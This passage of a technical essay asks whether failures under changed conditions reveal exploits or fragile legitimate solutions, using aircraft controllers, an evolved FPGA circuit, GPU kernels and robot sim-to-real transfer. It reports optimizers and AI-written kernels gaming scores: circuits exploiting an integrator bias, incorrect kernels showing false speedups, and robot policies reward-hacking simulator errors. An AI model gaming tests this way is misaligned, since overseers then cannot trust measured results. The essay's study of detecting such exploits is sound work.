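Grauer later rebuilt six models of the X-29 from Bosworth's data, covering three flight conditions with both the main digital controller and its analog backup. The digital controller had a phase margin of 49 degrees in the landing configuration, where the pole was 1.5, and 35 degrees at Mach 0.9 and 8,000 feet, where the pole was 5.1. At the second condition, about 43 milliseconds of extra delay would eliminate the margin.

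The X-29 made 374 test flights between 1984 and 1992 without incident. Its controller was fragile, but it transferred well to the real aircraft because the models were accurate enough. The controller would have passed an invariance test that consisted of flying the aircraft, but it would have failed a simulation test that added 50 milliseconds of delay at Mach 0.9.

Watching the aircraft fly would not have revealed how close it was to instability. Gera compared the predicted responses with those for a loop gain 25% higher. The difference was much easier to see in the frequency measurements than in a recording of the aircraft's motion after a stick movement.

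### Where the 40 came from

Bode's theorem is exact, but Stein's estimate depends heavily on the available bandwidth. He set this at 40 radians per second because the fuselage of an aircraft this size typically begins to bend at about that frequency, and because the flight computer, running at 80 cycles per second, could pass signals faithfully up to 30 or 40 radians per second.

Grauer found that 40 was a suitable value but that neither explanation was right. The X-29's structure began to vibrate at about 70 radians per second. The computer alternated between pitch and sideways control, so each got only 40 updates a second, but that was fast enough. The main limit came from the actuators, which began to lag at about 20 radians per second, and from how the controller compensated for them.

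In one of the models, Grauer added the parts of the loop in stages. With the basic controller, actuators and airframe, the effective bandwidth was about 25. The pitch sensor and filters that block structural vibrations reduced it to about 16 and cut the phase margin from 40 to 25 degrees. The designers had then added *lead compensation*, which responds to the trend of a signal to offset some of the lag. This raised the bandwidth to about 40 and the phase margin to 39 degrees. The integral stayed at 3.05π at every stage, as the model's pole of 3.05 requires, so lead compensation had only spread the sensitivity over a wider range of frequencies.

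This weakens Stein's argument in one respect. He described the available bandwidth as a property of the hardware that no controller could change, but Grauer's result shows that the controller partly determines it. A better controller could therefore perform somewhat better than an estimate based on hardware alone would predict.

The formula is also a poor predictor. An engineer who knew only about the actuators might have set Ωa to 20, which gives a peak of nearly 3 and a far too pessimistic guaranteed phase margin of 19 degrees. With Ωa at 40, the formula gives a peak of about 1.6 for the Mach 0.9 condition, but the models had peaks of 2.7 with the digital controller and 2.0 with the backup. A high peak also does not always mean a small phase margin. At Mach 0.7 the digital controller had a peak of 1.8, which guarantees only 32 degrees, but its phase margin was 45.0 degrees. Grauer concludes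 that the method gives useful insight but is too imprecise for design, and that engineers should calculate margins directly from detailed models.

### Lowering the requirement for the X-59

Grauer revisited the X-29 because of the X-59, an aircraft that NASA and Lockheed Martin developed to produce a quieter sonic boom. The X-59's most unstable pole is about 3.1, roughly half the X-29's. But its structure also begins to vibrate at roughly half the frequency, about 33 radians per second, so its designers could not simply add lead compensation as the X-29's designers had.

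The project began with the margins required of military aircraft in general, which are meant to cover an aircraft's whole life cycle, but had trouble meeting them in parts of the flight envelope. Engineers therefore analyzed what this aircraft needed for its mission and set lower requirements.

Grauer then applied Stein's method to 203 flight conditions, using a bandwidth estimated from the hardware. The resulting peaks were too low, which made the aircraft look more robust than it did in the detailed models. Curves fitted to the models' own peaks suggested that the traditional margins would be hard to meet. But when Grauer read the gain and phase margins directly from the models, they were adequate. Some phase margins were still below 45 degrees, and the map of minimum phase margins includes large areas at around 40 degrees and some near 30.

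### The Gripen

Exempting an aircraft from a requirement does not make it safer. The Swedish JAS 39 Gripen is also unstable, with a pole about half the X-29's. Its prototype first flew on December 9, 1988. According to Aeroseum's *The Gripen*, it was coming in to land from its sixth flight on February 2, 1989, when it began to swing violently from side to side and crashed. The test pilot, Lars Rådeström, survived with minor injuries.

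The control hardware had not malfunctioned. An aircraft's control surfaces can move only so fast, and they lag when the controller commands faster movement. This delay reduces phase margin. Rundqwist and Ståhl-Gunnarsson (1996), engineers at the Gripen's manufacturer, Saab, write that the aircraft's control system typically provides a phase margin of 45 degrees, but that reaching a rate limit reduces the margins drastically. A pilot who reacts to the delayed response can then make the aircraft's swings worse. A second Gripen crashed in August 1993 for similar reasons. According to FlightGlobal, Saab's eventual remedy included filters that limit stick movements when the control surfaces approach their maximum speed.

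Even a controller with the standard 45 degrees of phase margin can run out of margin, because that figure applies to small movements. Stein simulated his X-29 controller with rate limits and found that it handled small commands, though with an overshoot of about 100%. As the commands grew, the control surfaces reached their maximum speed, and a slightly larger command made the aircraft diverge. If the control surfaces can produce only limited force, a large enough disturbance will push an unstable aircraft beyond recovery, whatever controller it uses.

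### When the task is fragile

None of these engineers thought that a controller with small margins was cheating. The X-29's controller did what its designers wanted, they knew how it worked, and its success did not depend on an error in their models. The controller's margins were small mainly because of the aircraft's unstable pole and the limited speed of its hardware.

Stein partly supports the view that the engineers should have refused the task. He recommended that the available bandwidth be at least ten times the unstable pole, whereas the X-29's was less than seven times, and he thought later aircraft were unlikely to be so unstable. This is a criticism of the airframe rather than the controller. Ruth and colleagues compare models of three airframes, one stable and two unstable. Of the unstable two, the one with a pole at 7.3 tolerates a gain increase of 6.7 decibels or a decrease of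 10.3, while the one with a pole at 12.9 tolerates only 4.7 and 4.3. They conclude that often the only real improvement is to the plant itself, through faster actuators, higher sampling rates or tighter control of the center of gravity. A test that counts low margins as a fault in the controller would lead engineers to fix the wrong thing, as happened on the X-29.

Suppose a tester required every flight controller to have a peak sensitivity of at most 1.31, because that guarantees the standard 45-degree phase margin. If Stein's figures are about right, every possible X-29 controller would fail, including all legitimate ones. By Bayes' rule, a failure would then multiply the odds of an exploit by at most 1, so it would not be evidence of an exploit even if every exploit failed too.

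It would be more worrying if a controller met the standard margins. If a controller for a simulated X-29 had a peak of 1.1, the simulator would most likely have left out some limit of the real hardware, such as actuator lag, and the controller would be exploiting the omission. A peak slightly below Stein's estimate could still be legitimate, given Grauer's corrections.

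## Circuits and programs tuned to one chip

The X-29's engineers could calculate its margins because they had equations for the aircraft. There may be no equations for a solution found by trial and error on a physical device, and nobody may know what the solution depends on until someone changes the device. Adrian Thompson of the University of Sussex evolved a circuit of this kind directly on a chip and described it in *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (1996).

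### Telling two tones apart without a clock

The chip was a *field-programmable gate array* (FPGA), a grid of small logic cells that software can rewire. Each cell receives signals from its four neighbors, computes a simple logical function of them and passes signals on. Thompson used a 10×10 corner of a 64×64 grid. Each cell's function and connections were set by 18 bits, so a 1,800-bit string, the *genotype*, described a whole circuit.

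The circuit had one input and one output. The output was supposed to settle at one voltage when the input was a 1 kHz square wave and at another when it was a 10 kHz square wave. Thompson supplied no components outside the chip and no clock, which would have made the task easy by letting the circuit time the input. A signal passes through a cell in less than five nanoseconds, while one cycle of the slower tone lasts a millisecond, more than 200,000 times as long. Many people told Thompson the task would be impossible.

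He searched for a circuit with a *genetic algorithm*, which imitates breeding and selection:

1. Generate 50 random genotypes.
2. Load each one onto the chip, play it five half-second bursts of each tone in random order, and score its output.
3. Copy the best genotype unchanged into the next generation.
4. Fill the other 49 places with offspring, favoring high-ranking parents. There is a 70% chance of splicing two parents together, and an average of 2.7 random mutations per genotype.
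5. Return to step 2.

Each circuit took five seconds to test, so 5,000 generations took two to three weeks. The best circuit in the first generation put out a constant 5 volts regardless of the input. By generation 220, the best one roughly copied its input to its output. Around generation 1,400, the output was mostly high for one tone and mostly low for the other, with waveforms in between that would be unfamiliar to a digital designer. By generation 3,500, the output looked perfect on an oscilloscope, apart from rare spikes that disappeared around generation 4,100.

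### The circuits that copied their input

The score depended on a device called an integrator, which added up the output voltage over each burst. Thompson made the score proportional to

|k₁ × (total for the 1 kHz bursts) − k₂ × (total for the 10 kHz bursts)|

When k₁ and k₂ had the same value, which is the obvious choice, the search got stuck on circuits that merely copied their input. Such a circuit should score zero, because a square wave is high half the time at either frequency. But the integrator responded slightly differently to the two frequencies, so copying received a small positive score, and small changes to a copying circuit did not improve on it.

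Thompson therefore measured the effect and set k₁ to 1/30,730.746 and k₂ to 1/30,527.973, so that a direct connection from input to output would score zero. The ratio of the two constants implies that the integrator read the slower tone about 0.7% too high relative to the faster one.

The copying circuits were exploits. They scored through a measurement error and could not usefully tell the tones apart. The designer rejected them as soon as he understood them.

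### Cells with no path to the output

To find out how the final circuit worked, Thompson first removed everything that had no chain of connections to the output, which left about half of it. Then a program picked cells at random and held each one at a constant 0 or 1, keeping the change if the score did not fall. Some cells had effects too small for the program to detect, so he checked those by watching the oscilloscope for several minutes at a time. Eventually he could hold all but 32 of the 100 cells constant without changing the circuit's behavior.

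Some of those 32 cells had no connected path to the output. Holding one of them constant severely damaged the circuit's performance, although no other cell used its result. Thompson suggested that such cells affected their neighbors through the power-supply wiring or electromagnetic coupling.

The manufacturer designed the cells for digital logic, but a logic gate is physically a handful of transistors that amplify a signal so strongly that it normally ends up at 0 or 1. When gates feed back into one another without a clock, their voltages can vary continuously, and the evolved circuit seems to have used this. Human designers avoid such arrangements because predicting their behavior would require equations for every piece of metal and silicon involved.

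Thompson knew all this and approved of the circuit. He had set out to let evolution use the chip's physical behavior freely, instead of treating the chip as a fast simulator of a designer's model. He thought this freedom explained how so few cells could do the job.

Thompson's experiment involved two kinds of unintended physical effects. He corrected for the integrator's bias because it raised the score of circuits that did not do the task, but he accepted the coupling between cells because it helped a circuit that did.

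### Changing the temperature and the location

During evolution, the chip's case stayed within about 5°C of 31.2°C. At 31.2°C, Thompson's final circuit had plenty of margin in frequency. Its output was steady at 5 volts for input frequencies above 4.5 kHz and at 0 volts for those below 1.6 kHz.

The circuit's temperature margin was much smaller. When Thompson warmed the chip to 43.0°C by putting a 60-watt light bulb near it, the output for the 10 kHz tone began to drop briefly to 0 volts. When he cooled it to 23.5°C by opening the laboratory windows on a chilly evening, the output for the 1 kHz tone began to jump briefly to 5 volts. The circuit could measure time only by the natural speed of its components, which changes with temperature. Thompson thought it was unreasonable to expect the circuit to work outside the range in which it had evolved. His Sussex colleague Layzell (1998), in *The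 'Evolvable Motherboard'*, called that range small by conventional standards.

Thompson also expected problems if the same configuration ran on another chip of the same type, since no two chips have exactly the same delays and capacitances. To investigate, he moved the final population to a different 10×10 region of the same chip. The circuit that had been best in the original region scored about 7% lower in the new one. However, another circuit in the population came within 0.1% of a perfect score, and 100 more generations restored perfect performance. At five seconds per circuit, those generations would take about seven hours, compared with weeks for the original run. When he moved the new population back to the original region, the formerly best circuit again did worse, but another worked perfectly.

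The best single circuit failed this test if passing requires flawless output, but the population it belonged to almost passed, so the result depends on which of the two counts as the solution.

A copying circuit would have done much better, because it needs only a path from the input to the output. A warmer chip or a different region should hardly affect it, and the same integrator would still give it a high score. An invariance test based on temperature or location would therefore pass the exploit and fail the circuit that could tell the tones apart. A tester could catch the copying circuit by replacing the integrator, but only someone who already suspected the integrator would think of that.

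### Selecting for robustness

The score never required the final circuit to work on more than one patch of silicon, so someone could still argue that the circuit exploited a gap in the task. Thompson regarded over-tailoring as the outstanding problem with his method. He imagined that a circuit of this kind might decode data sent over a telephone line, and a company selling thousands of modems could not have used one that stopped working on a warm day. But the company would be rejecting the circuit because it was fragile, and would have no reason to doubt that it distinguished the tones.

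Thompson planned to fix the problem by evaluating each genotype on about ten FPGAs from separate manufacturing batches, holding the chips at different temperatures with heat pumps, and varying their supply voltages. The chips could run in parallel, so evaluating each circuit would take no longer, but the search would need ten times the hardware, plus temperature control. He did not promise success, because no set of ten chips covers every combination of conditions. In 1998 he described the first results of scoring circuits under varied physical conditions as encouraging.

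Selection of this kind can also discard useful circuits. A circuit that depends on the peculiarities of one chip will score badly on the other nine, however well it works on the first. If someone needs only one device and can keep it at a steady temperature, that circuit may have been the better choice.

### Why the fastest GPU code is specific to one chip

Software engineers make a similar choice when they write code for graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most of the computation in AI. A GPU program is called a *kernel*, and many thousands of *threads* run it at the same time (*RESOLVE*, 2026). A kernel's speed depends on how well it divides the work among those threads and keeps data close to the parts of the chip that need it. GPUs differ in their memory sizes, number of processors and available instructions.

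The details of a chip can be hard to guess. *ThunderKittens 2.0* (Sul and Ré, 2026), a report on a toolkit for writing kernels, describes NVIDIA's B200, which has 148 processors. Programmers can group these into clusters that share memory. With clusters of two, all 148 processors work at once. Clusters of four should also use all 148, but Sul and Ré found that only 132 were active at a time, and with clusters of sixteen only 112. They suspect that NVIDIA left out some of the wiring between processors. They also struggled for weeks with a kernel that was about 10% too slow, until they realized that the manual guaranteed the order of two instructions but misspelled the name of one. They could then remove the code that made one instruction wait for the other.

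Knowledge like this improves performance on one GPU generation but may be useless on the next. *GPU Performance Portability Needs Autotuning* (Ringlein, Parnell and Stoica, 2025) compares implementations of attention, the operation that lets a language model relate each word to the others. A generic version takes 29 lines of code but runs 6 to 13 times slower than the specialized libraries. The specialized library for NVIDIA GPUs has nearly 70,000 lines. Engineers had to rework more than 40% of it by hand to get top speed from an AMD chip, and needed over a year to adapt it to Hopper, a newer NVIDIA generation. *Deploying DeepSeek on GB200 NVL72 with PD and Large Scale EP* (LMSYS, 2025) reports that developers rewrote the matrix-multiplication library DeepGEMM to take advantage of Blackwell, the generation after Hopper.

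### An instruction used against its documentation

Most chip-specific code relies on features the manufacturer has documented. The Chinese AI company DeepSeek went beyond them in *DeepEP*, a library it released in 2025 to move data between GPUs for *mixture-of-experts* models. These models send each piece of text to a few specialized subnetworks, often on different GPUs, so communication can easily become the bottleneck.

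A GPU keeps copies of recently used data in small, fast memories called caches. One NVIDIA load instruction reads through a cache that is not kept up to date with changes made elsewhere. The instruction is meant for data that isn't changing, and it is fast and safe for that use. DeepEP uses it to read data that is changing. NVIDIA's rules leave the result undefined in this case, so the chip is allowed to return an out-of-date value.

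DeepSeek's engineers found this by trial and error. They first tried a simpler form of the instruction, which was much faster than the proper one, but the results could be "incorrect or dirty". They then read in the manual that this cache and the L1 cache are the same hardware on Hopper. The instruction has an option to keep no copy in L1, so they guessed that using it would leave no stale copy to read. In tests on Hopper, the results were correct and performance was much better than with the proper instruction. In the documentation, they call this explanation a guess, show how to turn the trick off if kernels fail on other platforms, and list removing it as a goal.

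This case resembles Thompson's circuit, except that the designers found the trick themselves, disclosed it and endorsed it. On Hopper, the library delivers the right data because of a real property of the chip, but NVIDIA never promised that this property would continue to hold. The documentation lists no GPU on which the trick has failed, so this is a known risk rather than an observed failure.

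The trick may also have been temporary, a fragile solution that engineers endorsed while it was the best they had. In the documentation for the second version of DeepSeek's *DeepEP*, the option to turn the trick off applies only to the older methods, which suggests that the new ones don't use it. The second version still reaches up to 1.3 times the peak performance of the first.

Sul and Ré also removed a safeguard, but they justified it differently. Their code contained two *fences*, instructions that make sure earlier writes to memory are visible before a calculation starts. The fences noticeably slowed matrix multiplication. Sul and Ré traced the required ordering step by step through NVIDIA's manual, found that other instructions already guaranteed it, and deleted both fences. Running the two libraries on one GPU would not distinguish the changes, because both give correct results without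 the safeguard. But Sul and Ré's change should work on any chip that follows the manual for those instructions, while DeepSeek's needs testing on each new chip.

### Losing speed on another GPU

When engineers move a correct kernel to a different GPU, the most common measured loss is in speed. Ringlein and colleagues wrote an attention kernel with adjustable settings, such as the size of the blocks it divides the data into. For each of several workloads, they found the best settings on an NVIDIA A100 and on an AMD MI250, then swapped them. Performance dropped by at least 20%, and in the worst case the kernel ran at 7% of its speed with the best settings for that chip. With some settings, the kernel did not run at all on the other chip.

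The same kernel performed well when its settings were chosen separately for each GPU, reaching between 78% and 230% of the speed of the specialized libraries. The search took up to 24 hours per platform. *Portable to Efficient* (2026) similarly found that the best settings were two to seven times faster than the median ones on GPUs from AMD, NVIDIA, Intel and Apple. A strategy can therefore transfer well even when one version of it does not, so retuning may be a fairer test than zero-shot transfer.

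Another remedy is to ship several versions of a kernel and pick one for each situation. In *A Few Fit Most*, Hochgraf (2025) found that for matrix multiplication this often came within 10% of the theoretical maximum, and that it carried over to devices that weren't used to choose the versions.

Kernels written by AI systems show the same dependence on the chip, though less consistently. In *KernelFoundry*, Wiedemann, Leboutet and colleagues (2026) used language models to evolve kernels for 20 tasks on two Intel GPUs, one integrated into a laptop processor and one a separate card. They then ran each kernel on the other GPU. On each GPU, the kernel evolved there was faster in 70% of the tasks. The typical advantage was about 30% on the integrated GPU but only 4% on the card. In the remaining tasks, the kernel evolved on the other GPU was at least as fast.

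Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *KernelBenchX*, ran correct AI-written kernels on six NVIDIA GPUs and compared each with PyTorch, the standard software library, on the same GPU. A typical kernel's speedup was 2.15 times as large on its best GPU as on its worst, and one kernel's was 21.4 times as large. PyTorch was faster than 18% of the correct kernels on the A100 and 76% on the L20.

These two figures allow a rough estimate of how often legitimate solutions fail. On the A100, 82% of the kernels beat PyTorch, but only 24% did on the L20. If both figures count the same kernels, at least 70% of those that beat PyTorch on the A100 failed to do so on the L20. Suppose a tester uses the change of GPU as an invariance test, and nearly all these kernels are honest. Even if every exploit failed the test, a failure would multiply the odds of an exploit by at most about 1.4, which would raise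 a probability of 20% to about 26%.

A kernel's speed relative to PyTorch can change between GPUs partly because PyTorch may be better optimized for one than for another, so a kernel can lose its lead without running any slower. Results can also improve on a different GPU. In *KernelBench* (2025), the share of harder tasks on which kernels by the model DeepSeek R1 were correct and faster than PyTorch rose from 36% on one NVIDIA GPU to 47% on another.

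Other measurements are more favorable to transfer. *FastKernels* (2026) compared kernels for 46 AI model architectures on two recent NVIDIA GPUs and found average throughput gains of 1.22 times on the B200 and 1.19 times on the H200. A few architectures had large losses, such as Mamba, which dropped from 2.10 to 1.08. *CUDA-L1* (2025) reports that kernels optimized by AI for the A100 still averaged speedups of 2.38 to 3.85 times on other NVIDIA GPUs. A few extreme results can dominate such averages, and the largest single speedup was 368 times. Wiedemann and colleagues also warn that some common benchmark tasks in this field have inefficient baselines or leave room for cheating, and they kept only 111 of the 250 tasks in KernelBench.

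### Giving wrong answers on another GPU

Generated code can stay correct across chips while its speed varies widely. In *KernelGenBench* (2026), an AI agent wrote new kernels for 110 operations on each of six hardware platforms. It was right 83% to 96% of the time on all of them, but its speed relative to the baseline fell from 0.86 on NVIDIA to 0.18 on one other platform. Wrong answers are more serious than slow ones and look more suspicious, but they can also have innocent causes.

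A correct kernel can give slightly different results on different chips. Computers round after each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits, and different chips may split up a long sum differently. Requiring identical digits would reject many correct kernels, so *Kernel Contracts* (2026) calls a result "silently wrong" only if it differs by more than a justified tolerance and nothing signals the problem.

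Real errors often come from *races*, in which two threads use the same memory in no fixed order and at least one of them changes it, so the result depends on timing. *KernelArmor* (2026) describes an AI-optimized kernel in which one group of threads reads a value and then resets it to zero. If a second group that needs the value arrives after the reset, it reads zero and the kernel computes an incorrect gradient. The error doesn't appear when the second group arrives earlier, so a race can go unnoticed on the chip used for testing and show up on one with different timing. Software tools miss some races. In a post on the PyTorch developers' forum, *Race conditions in persistent kernels*, engineers trace occasional wrong outputs to a missing fence that NVIDIA's own checking tool did not detect.

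Programmers can also rely on rules that nobody has written down. GPUs run threads in groups, usually of 32, called *warps*. When the threads of a warp take different branches of a program, programmers may assume that they will regroup where the branches meet. *WarpDRF* (Chen, Cogumbreiro and colleagues, 2026) tested this assumption with 10,000 generated programs on 16 combinations of hardware and programming language. It held in every program on the AMD and Apple chips. On two NVIDIA chips programmed in CUDA, NVIDIA's own language, about 14% of the programs grouped threads differently than expected. A program that depends on the assumption could therefore work on one manufacturer's GPUs and give wrong results on another's.

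A program can fail even when the chip stays the same. Chen and colleagues compiled one small program twice for the same NVIDIA chip, once with the compiler set to an older target and once with it set to a newer one. The build for the newer target gave the expected result everywhere, while the build for the older target produced 128 wrong values out of 320.

They also examined 95 kernels in llama.cpp, a popular program for running language models, and judged 18 to be buggy. In 12 of the 18, the bug appears only if a calculation has already produced an invalid number. The developers of llama.cpp have fixed one of the other six. The bugs are ordinary mistakes, not exploits or strategies that anyone would endorse. An invariance test that catches them is useful, as long as nobody reads the result as evidence of cheating.

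Kernels that cheat may be harder to catch by changing the chip. Wiedemann and colleagues note that incorrect kernels that happen to pass a benchmark's test cases have shown false speedups of up to 50 times. If a kernel skips most of the calculation and the test inputs don't reveal the omission, it will skip the same work on any GPU that can run it, and the same test cases will still accept its answers.

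## Agile robot movements that fail on first transfer

A robot movement that fails on its first try outside the simulator may need only retuning, just as a GPU kernel that runs slowly on a new chip may need only new settings. This is harder to show for the robot movement.

A four-legged robot that gallops well in simulation might fall on its third stride in the laboratory for at least two reasons. The gallop may be an exploit that depends on something impossible that the simulator allowed, such as a foot that grips the floor harder than any rubber could. Or it may be a legitimate strategy with a small margin, physically sound but tuned to slightly wrong numbers. For example, if the real motors respond 20 milliseconds later than the simulated ones, every foot lands late, and at a gallop there is little time to recover.

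### Mapping the gaits of a small robot

Mouret, Koos and Doncieux (2013), in *Crossing the Reality Gap*, studied this problem on a four-legged robot built from a kit. Its eight motors swung back and forth once a second, and two numbers between 0 and 1 determined the whole gait. The target angle of each motor at time t was

α = (5π/12) × (±p₁ − p₂ sin(2πt − φ))

Here p₁ sets the angle around which the motor swings and p₂ sets how far it swings. The sign and the phase φ depend on the motor's position on the body. A gait's score was the distance the robot covered in 10 seconds.

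The researchers used an evolutionary algorithm to find the best gait in a simulator. Over ten runs, the winning gaits covered an average of 1,294 mm in simulation but only 411 mm on the real robot. The standard deviation of the real distances was 425 mm, so some gaits transferred far better than others.

Because the gaits varied in only two numbers, the researchers could map the whole range with 5,500 trials on the real robot and 5,500 in simulation. The simulated map had four main peaks, but the real map seemed to have only one. In one corner of the map, gaits scored high in simulation and very low on the robot. Elsewhere, many gaits covered more than 900 mm in both settings, about as far as hand-tuned gaits. The simulated and real movements of these gaits also looked alike.

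Mouret and colleagues trace most of the gap to two causes. The simulator modeled slipping feet poorly, so gaits with complicated foot contacts behaved differently on a real floor, and small inaccuracies affect less stable gaits more. Nothing stops an optimizer from exploiting badly modeled physics that raises the score, and they write that the best simulated solutions often rely heavily on unrealistic effects. But they expect even the best solutions in reality to be "highly tuned behaviors instead of simpler, more robust behaviors." If they are right, the fastest legitimate gait is likely to be fragile.

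### Searching where the simulator is accurate

Their remedy, the *transferability approach*, steers the search away from gaits that the simulator gets wrong. To measure how wrong it is about a gait, they record the path of the robot's center, c, in both settings and add up the squared distances between matching points:

disparity = Σ |c_sim(t) − c_real(t)|²

The algorithm predicts the disparity from a few real tests, because testing every gait on the robot would defeat the purpose of having a simulator. It describes each gait by the distance it covers, its average body height and its final heading in simulation. It then estimates the disparity of an untested gait from those of the tested gaits, giving the most similar ones the most weight.

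The search has two objectives, a long distance in simulation and a small predicted disparity. It runs for 200 generations with 40 candidates in each. Every 20 generations, the researchers test the candidate that differs most from the others on the real robot, which improves the predictions. At the end, they choose the fastest gait whose predicted disparity is acceptable.

Limited to about ten real trials, this approach found gaits that took the robot farther than those from any other method in the comparison, including evolution directly on the robot. *20 Years of Reality Gap* (Mouret and Chatzilygeroudis, 2017) reports that simulated and real scores differed by less than 10% with the approach and by more than 100% without it. The search still did not find the best gaits, which covered about 1,500 mm both in simulation and on the robot.

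The disparity does not distinguish exploits from mistimed gaits. Two gaits could follow the same 1,400 mm path in simulation and the same 400 mm path on the robot. One might push off with a grip that no real foot has. The other might lose its rhythm because the motors are slightly slow, and would cover 1,300 mm on the robot if someone adjusted its timing. Both have the same disparity, so the search penalizes them equally. It would also penalize a gait that did much better on the robot than in simulation, because the disparity measures only the simulator's error.

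This makes sense for an engineer who has ten trials and needs a robot that walks. Discarding a gait that someone could have rescued loses little if another one works. But the discarded gaits are not necessarily cheats. Mouret and Chatzilygeroudis use the word "cheating" for behaviors that don't transfer, and it fits their examples well, such as simulated robots that "explode" and so travel at high speed. In the same paper, however, they say that a simulator should typically have low confidence in any highly dynamic behavior, and in any behavior that depends strongly on the friction coefficient. Both descriptions also fit legitimate movements, such as a person sprinting on a running track.

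### Correcting the simulator and trying again

One way to separate the two explanations is to correct the simulator, retrain the policy in it and try the movement again. Gao, Xiao and colleagues (2025) did this in *ASAP* with the Unitree G1, a humanoid robot. They took movements from videos of people, including celebrations by Cristiano Ronaldo and LeBron James, and adapted them to the robot's body. They then trained policies in simulation to follow these movements closely. On the real robot, the policies followed the movements, but not well.

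The correction works as follows:

1. Run the policies on the real robot, recording its state s and action a at each moment.
2. Put the simulated robot into a recorded state, apply the recorded action and compare the result with what the real robot did next.
3. Train a second network to add a correction Δ(s, a) to the action, so that f_sim(s, a + Δ(s, a)) ≈ f_real(s, a), where f gives the next state.
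4. Freeze this network, leave it in the simulator and continue training the original policy there with the same reward.
5. Run the retrained policy on the robot without the correction.

For example, if the simulated motors are too strong, the correction learns to weaken the commands to the legs. A jump that the real robot cannot make then fails in the simulator too, so the policy has to learn to manage with weaker motors.

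Correcting all 23 joints would have required more than 400 recorded clips, but fast movements overheated the motors, and two robots broke during data collection. Gao and colleagues therefore used 100 clips to correct only the four ankle joints, whose mechanical linkage is hard to simulate. After retraining, the average position error fell by 18% for a kick, from 61.2 to 50.2 mm. For James's "Silencer" celebration, which involves balancing on one leg, it fell by 30%, from 159 to 112 mm, although the correction's training data did not include that movement.

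These failures were partial, and the repairs were modest. The improvement may also have come simply from extra training under disturbances, which might make any policy more robust. Gao and colleagues tested this by moving policies from one simulator to a second one that stood in for reality. Retraining with random noise on the actions reduced the error, but not to the 126 mm achieved with the learned correction, so more accurate physics helped beyond what the noise did.

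Their other comparisons suggest that "tuned to slightly wrong numbers" does not fully explain why these movements fail. For the hardest movements, the error after a move between simulators was 175 mm with no retraining, 186 mm after retraining with better values for the robot's mass, balance point and motor gains, and 129 mm after retraining with the learned correction. A policy tested in the simulator that trained it had an error of 116 mm. Adjusting a few fixed numbers was not enough, because the correction had to vary with what the robot was doing. *Simulator Adaptation for Sim-to-Real Learning of Legged Locomotion via Proprioceptive Distribution Matching* (2026) also distinguishes wrong fixed parameters from effects that depend on the robot's state, such as friction, torque limits and delay. A movement can be sound even if the simulator leaves out a whole mechanism, as long as the movement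 does not depend on that mechanism being absent.

### Failures with a known cause

In several experiments in *HumanoidNDM* (2026), the researchers created a mismatch between the simulator and the real robot by training policies for the G1 in simulation and then attaching weights to the real robot. They therefore knew in advance what the simulator had wrong, which is unusual. They trained a neural network on recordings of the weighted robot to predict its motion, then used those predictions to fine-tune each policy toward the same reference movement as before.

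| Movement and added weight | Original policy | After fine-tuning | Trained in simulation with the weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-leg balance, 1.5 kg on each calf: time in the air | 0.00 s | 1.90 s | 0.40 s |
| Arm swing, 1.5 kg on the left hand: height reached | 0.98 m | 1.40 m | 1.43 m |
| Capping a pen, 0.75 kg on the left hand: remaining distance | 3.50 cm | 0.00 cm | 0.00 cm |

Fine-tuning took 50 recordings for the pen movement and 200 for each of the others. The researchers repeated each test only three times, but the differences are large.

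The original balancing policy failed completely by this measure. The cause was a pair of weights that the policy had never encountered, though someone who knew only that it worked in simulation and not on the robot might well suspect a trick. The last column also shows that knowing the cause of a failure may not be enough to fix it. Including the weights in the simulator gave a balance of only 0.40 seconds, probably because the simulator was wrong in other ways.

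### Jumping for height

A policy that has to follow a reference movement has little room to exploit errors in the simulator. Fey, Margolis and colleagues (2025) point out in *Bridging the Sim-to-Real Gap for Athletic Loco-Manipulation* that a task such as throwing a ball as far as possible gives a policy more freedom to exploit these errors, which they call reward hacking. To address this, they used real data to correct the model of the motors in a robot's arm before rewarding the policy for throwing, lifting and pulling.

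*Contact-UAN* (Fey, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from the same MIT laboratory, may be the closest existing test of the two explanations. The team trained G1 policies in a standard simulator and in one with a correction to its motor model, learned from 6.5 minutes of real walking. In each simulator, they first trained a policy to follow a reference jump. Both policies worked on the robot, although the one from the corrected simulator jumped higher. After further training with a reward for height, the policy from the corrected simulator jumped higher still and landed stably, even when someone pushed the robot. The policy from the standard simulator failed during landing.

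Fey and colleagues say this failure is consistent with a policy that exploits errors in the motor model. The timing supports this explanation, because the failure appeared only after the reward began to favor height over faithful imitation. But the robot also lands harder from a higher jump, which leaves even a legitimate landing less margin for error. The same motor error could therefore cause a fall even if the policy had gained nothing from it in simulation. The comparison is also weaker because only the policies from the standard simulator were trained with randomized robot properties. Retraining the failed policy in the corrected simulator would be more informative, because it would show whether the policy keeps its way of landing.

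The running experiments in the same paper are easier to interpret. At speeds up to 2.5 meters per second, the two policies ran about equally fast, but the one from the corrected simulator used 20% less torque. At a commanded speed of 3 meters per second, the policy from the corrected simulator reached 3.13 meters per second, while the other overheated the motors within seconds and the robot shut down into a safe mode. Until then, the policy that overheated was running properly, though it wasted energy. Neither simulator modeled motor temperature, so the better policy avoided overheating only by putting less load on the motors.

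Motor limits matter even more for acrobatics. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) explain in *OmniXtreme* that a motor delivers less torque at high speed, and that hard braking can trigger a robot's overcurrent protection. Simulators usually impose only simple limits, so a policy can follow a flip accurately in simulation and become unstable on hardware. They froze a policy trained this way and added a small network, trained under realistic motor limits, that adjusts its commands. The G1 could then perform flips and breakdancing moves. The original policy still supplied the basic commands, so the second stage refined the movements rather than replacing them. The second stage also varied the robot's starting pose and the terrain more widely, so the realistic motor limits may not account for all of the improvement.

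### What recovery proves

A real floor cannot supply a force that exists only in a simulator. So if a movement works on the real robot after retraining, it does not require false physics, whatever caused the first failure. The simulated robot that slid along with its legs hooked together did rely on false physics, so retraining could not make that movement work on a real robot.

Successful retraining is stronger evidence that the movement is legitimate than that the original policy was, because retraining changes the policy, and the first version may have relied on a simulation error for part of what it did. In the example of the jump with overestimated motors, if the retrained robot jumps just as high by crouching deeper, the height did not depend on the extra strength, although the shallow crouch did. If it can jump only half as high, jumping is legitimate, but the original height was never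 achievable on the real robot. Whether to call the first policy an exploit depends on whether its designers wanted the robot to jump at all or to reach that height.

Recovery also doesn't show whether the reward contains a mistake, such as the one the CoastRunners boat exploited. Reference movements make such mistakes less likely because they specify what the body should do, which a reward for height or distance does not.

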